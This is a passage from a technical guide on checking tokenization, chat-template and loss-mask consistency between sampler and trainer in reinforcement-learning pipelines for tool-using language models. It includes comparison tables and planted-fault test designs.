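| "4." and the end-of-turn marker | correct |
| "4." alone | the mask leaves out the policy's decision to stop |
| "assistant", a newline, "4." and the marker | the mask includes the template's opening |
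| "." and the marker | the mask is one position late |

A team that reads one random rollout will probably miss an occasional error. If an error affects 5% of rollouts, the team has to read 59 random rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing it. It is more efficient to read rollouts in which something unusual happened, such as a truncated turn, a failed parse or a tool reply that contains an example conversation.

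H + AVING and HAV + ING both appear as HAVING in decoded text, so a reader can spot a moved token boundary only if the display shows the boundaries or the token IDs.

### Miles's comparator

After each rollout, Miles compares its stored token list with a fresh rendering of the full message list. A test for identical tokens would raise an alarm whenever the policy had sampled a non-canonical tokenization, even though keeping those tokens is the purpose of the design. LMSYS therefore describes a comparison in two steps:

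1. Find the control tokens that mark message boundaries in both lists, and check that they are the same and in the same order.
2. Decode the tokens between these markers and compare the text.

Parsing and rendering unavoidably cause some differences in the assistant's text, so Miles logs these and continues. There must be no differences anywhere else, because the software produced that text by fixed rules.

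| Difference between the stored and rendered lists | Result |
| --- | --- |
| H + AVING against HAV + ING | passes, because the text is the same |
| Extra spaces in the policy's tool call | logged |
| Missing newline between two messages | error |
| Wrong role marker | error |
| Missing word in a tool's reply | error |

In Miles, the sampler continues from the same stored list that later goes to the trainer. A missing newline would be missing for both, so the policy would get correct credit while learning a format that the template never produces. LMSYS says a mismatch means that the trainer gets a context the model was never given, which isn't quite right for Miles.

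Tolerating differences in assistant messages can hide a serious error. Under Miles's loosest message matching, the stored tokens may contain a request for a.py when the harness requested b.py. The comparator would log this as an assistant difference, along with many harmless changes in spacing. A team that uses loose matching needs to compare tool names and arguments separately.

### Matching the template used in production

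A training template can pass all these tests and still differ from the one in the deployed product. Poolside warns that even a missing newline or trailing space can significantly degrade a model trained by reinforcement learning in deployment, but its report gives no measurements.

To prevent this, Poolside added an option to its production template that inserts the policy's sampled output unchanged into the assistant messages. After every generation step, the software renders the history with this option on and checks that the text exactly matches the decoded history stored during the rollout. Developers can edit the production template and the training code separately because any difference in the text around the assistant's output stops the run.

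Poolside says the check guarantees that the production template matches what the policy saw in training. This is true for role markers, tool replies and the spaces between messages, but not for the assistant's own reasoning and tool calls, because the option bypasses the part of the template that formats them. If the deployed agent sends parsed messages with the option off, the template could still change the spacing of an earlier tool call. The check also can't detect a moved token boundary, because it compares text.

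Verma's final test before deployment is to send one real request through the complete serving system and confirm that the tool call parses and runs. This can reveal that the server's parser expects a different format from the one used in training.

### Comparing log-probabilities during training

If the token lists match, the trainer and the sampler should assign nearly the same probability to every sampled token. The gap $d_t$, the trainer's log-probability minus the sampler's, should then be close to zero. The sampler's value has to be the one it stored during the rollout, because an old probability recomputed by the trainer hides the error. The usual summary is the average size of the gap over the trained tokens:

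$$\bar d=\frac{\sum_t m_t\,|d_t|}{\sum_t m_t}.$$

The divisor is easy to get wrong. Yang and colleagues warn that dividing by the number of micro-batches (the small groups of sequences that a GPU processes at once) instead of the number of trained tokens can make the result a thousand times too large. TorchRL's estimate of the divergence from the sampler is too small because it sets masked positions, such as tool output, to zero but still counts them in the average.

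Suppose a rollout has 1,000 trained tokens with an average gap of 0.013, and 9,000 tool tokens:

| Divisor | Reported gap |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 trained tokens | 0.013 |
| 10,000 tokens, including tool output | 0.0013 |
| 1 micro-batch | 13 |

A rare error can be hard to see in the average gap, even when the average is computed correctly. In the earlier example with invented probabilities, re-encoding HAVING gave ratios of 30 and 3 for its two tokens and 1.6 for the next word, which correspond to gaps of 3.40, 1.10 and 0.47. Among 10,000 trained tokens, these three gaps would raise the average only from 0.0130 to 0.0135.

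It helps to group the gaps by their distance from a turn boundary. Suppose a rollout has 40 turns of 250 trained tokens, and the training code adds a newline between turns that was missing from the sampler's prompts. If this adds 0.5 to the gap at the first token of each later turn, the results are:

| Tokens | Average gap without the error | Average gap with the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All trained tokens | 0.013 | 0.015 |
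| First token of each turn | 0.013 | 0.50 |

The first row could be mistaken for ordinary variation, but the second shows a clear problem and where to look for it. A token boundary can shift inside a word anywhere in a turn, so the log should also include the largest individual gaps and the text around them.

TorchRL also reports the effective sample size, a measure of how evenly the importance ratios $w_t$ are spread. Divided by the number of tokens $n$, it is

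$$\frac{\left(\sum_t w_t\right)^2}{n\sum_t w_t^2}.$$

The normalized effective sample size of the per-token ratios of trainer to sampler probability is 1 if all the ratios are equal. If one token among 10,000 has a ratio of 30 and the rest have a ratio of 1, it falls to 0.92, a much more visible change than in the average gap. But if that one ratio is 1/30 instead, it only falls to 0.9999. It therefore helps find rare tokens that re-encoding replaced with common ones, but barely changes when common tokens are replaced with rare ones.

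All these figures should be computed from the ratios before any correction. Miles records the ratio before applying its upper limit, which is 2 by default. After that limit, ratios of 2.1 and 30 would both appear as 2. If a filter such as verl's rejects a token, any statistic computed with the new mask excludes that token.

Yao and colleagues found that numerical differences alone can produce extreme gaps between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities for some tokens, so a large gap doesn't prove that the tokens differ. To find the cause, a team can run the trainer on the exact prompt and response tokens that the sampler recorded, using the weights that generated them. If the gap disappears, the training code had changed the token list, and if it remains, the two systems compute different probabilities for the same tokens.

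Using the original weights also removes the effect of learning. Yang and colleagues note that learning can slowly widen the measured gap even when there is no fault.

### When the whole pipeline re-encodes consistently

Many checks compare one part of the training data with another, so they pass if every part contains the same error. Suppose a harness stores only text, and after the rollout the training code retokenizes the conversation, builds the mask from the new tokens and recomputes the old probabilities for them. If the policy sampled "HAVING" as H + AVING but the training code encodes it as HAV + ING, every list in the trainer is based on HAV + ING, and these checks pass.

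| Check | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal lengths, binary and non-empty mask | pass | All lists come from the same encoding |
| Mask against recomputed log-probabilities | pass | Both cover the same re-encoded tokens |
| Reading the trained text | pass | The word is still HAVING |
| Miles's comparator | pass | The text and message markers match |
| Poolside's template assertion | pass | The text matches |
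| Ratio to recomputed probabilities | pass | The ratio starts at 1 |
| Gap to the sampler's stored log-probabilities | fail | The gaps are 3.40 and 1.10 |
| Token numbers against the sampler's record | fail | The numbers differ |

Only the last two checks use information saved during sampling. If re-encoding had changed the number of tokens, it would no longer match the number of stored log-probabilities, and the length test would fail as well. A team that saved neither the token IDs nor the log-probabilities can't detect the error from the rollout's text.

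### Which checks find which errors

The next table assumes that the sampler's records are available. "Basic" tests that the lengths are equal and that the mask is binary and non-empty. "Mask record" compares the mask with the positions that have log-probabilities, and "Token IDs" is the loop over the recorded calls.

| Error | Basic | Mask record | Token IDs | Miles's comparator | Poolside's assertion | Log-probability gap |
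| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Re-encoded target with the same token count | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Correct target after re-encoded history | no | no | yes | no | no | usually |
| Newline missing for both sampler and trainer | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Production template differs in the text between messages | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Tool reply in the loss | no | yes | no | no | no | sometimes |
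| End-of-turn marker left out of the loss | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Mask of all zeros | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Mask shifted inside the loss code | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Tool tokens counted in the loss divisor | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Correct mask that the trainer ignores | no | no | no | no | no | no |

The log-probability gap can reveal a tool reply in the loss only if the program stores zeros for its missing log-probabilities. A tool token that the trainer gives a probability of 0.001 would then have a gap of 6.9.

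None of these checks finds the last three errors, because the input lists are correct and the fault is in how the trainer uses them. NVIDIA's *Training on text that contains &lt;image&gt;* describes how a different kind of mask, one for image tokens, can be ignored. A model without a parameter for this mask could accept it as an extra argument and not use it, and the run would look the same as one that had applied it. NVIDIA's code therefore checks that the model declares the parameter before sending the mask.

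### Planting faults: a worked design

A team can test its checks by introducing an error on purpose. *Miles v0.1* describes a similar test for model weights. Before the first transfer from the trainer, the software fills the sampler's weights with random values. Any weight the transfer misses keeps its random value, so the comparison with the trainer fails.

Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test for tokens or masks, so the following design is an illustration and not a reported experiment. It starts with a saved batch that passes every check. Each test then changes a fresh copy of the batch in one way:

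| Planted fault | Checks that should fail |
| --- | --- |
| Split one sampled token, but leave the mask and log-probabilities alone | equal lengths, token IDs |
| Split one sampled token, extend the mask and recompute the log-probabilities | token IDs |
| Replace H + AVING with HAV + ING | token IDs, log-probability gap |
| Set the mask to one over a tool's reply | mask record |

The second fault simulates a pipeline that re-encodes consistently. If the checks catch the first fault but miss the second, the team is relying on length mismatches, which many real errors don't cause.

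Two more tests check the loss code. Both require turning off any KL penalty and entropy bonus. The first sets the advantage to zero at every sampled token and to one at every tool and template token. With a correct mask, the gradient is exactly zero. If the trainer ignores the mask or shifts it by one position, some tool or template tokens enter the loss and make the gradient nonzero.

The second check adds 100 masked tokens after the end of the calculator rollout. Each prediction depends only on earlier tokens, so the added tokens can't affect the predictions before them, and the gradient should stay the same apart from rounding. If the divisor wrongly counts every token after the prompt, it rises from 43 to 143 and the gradient shrinks to 30% of its previous size.

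A last test covers the whole path from the tool to the weight update. You can append a different random string to a tool reply in each of 64 rollouts, replace the real rewards with random zeros and ones, and then measure the log-probability of each string in its original context before and after one small update. If tool output is in the loss, the strings from rollouts with a positive advantage should become more probable and the others less probable. If the mask is correct, the changes should be largely unrelated to the advantages.

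The strings at the end of the tool replies have to differ between rollouts. If they were all the same, the positive and negative advantages would push the string's probability in opposite directions and mostly cancel, so the test could miss the error.

With 64 rollouts, the correlation between the advantages and the changes would have a standard deviation of about 0.13 by chance alone, so a value above 0.4 would be strong evidence of a fault. Training on the policy's own tokens can also slightly change the predictions for nearby tool text. To see how large a correlation a real fault produces, the team should run the test once with the tool replies unmasked, then repeat both the masked and unmasked versions with new random rewards. The team should leave out any rollout in which the policy copied the string into its own response, because those copies are sampled tokens and belong in the loss.
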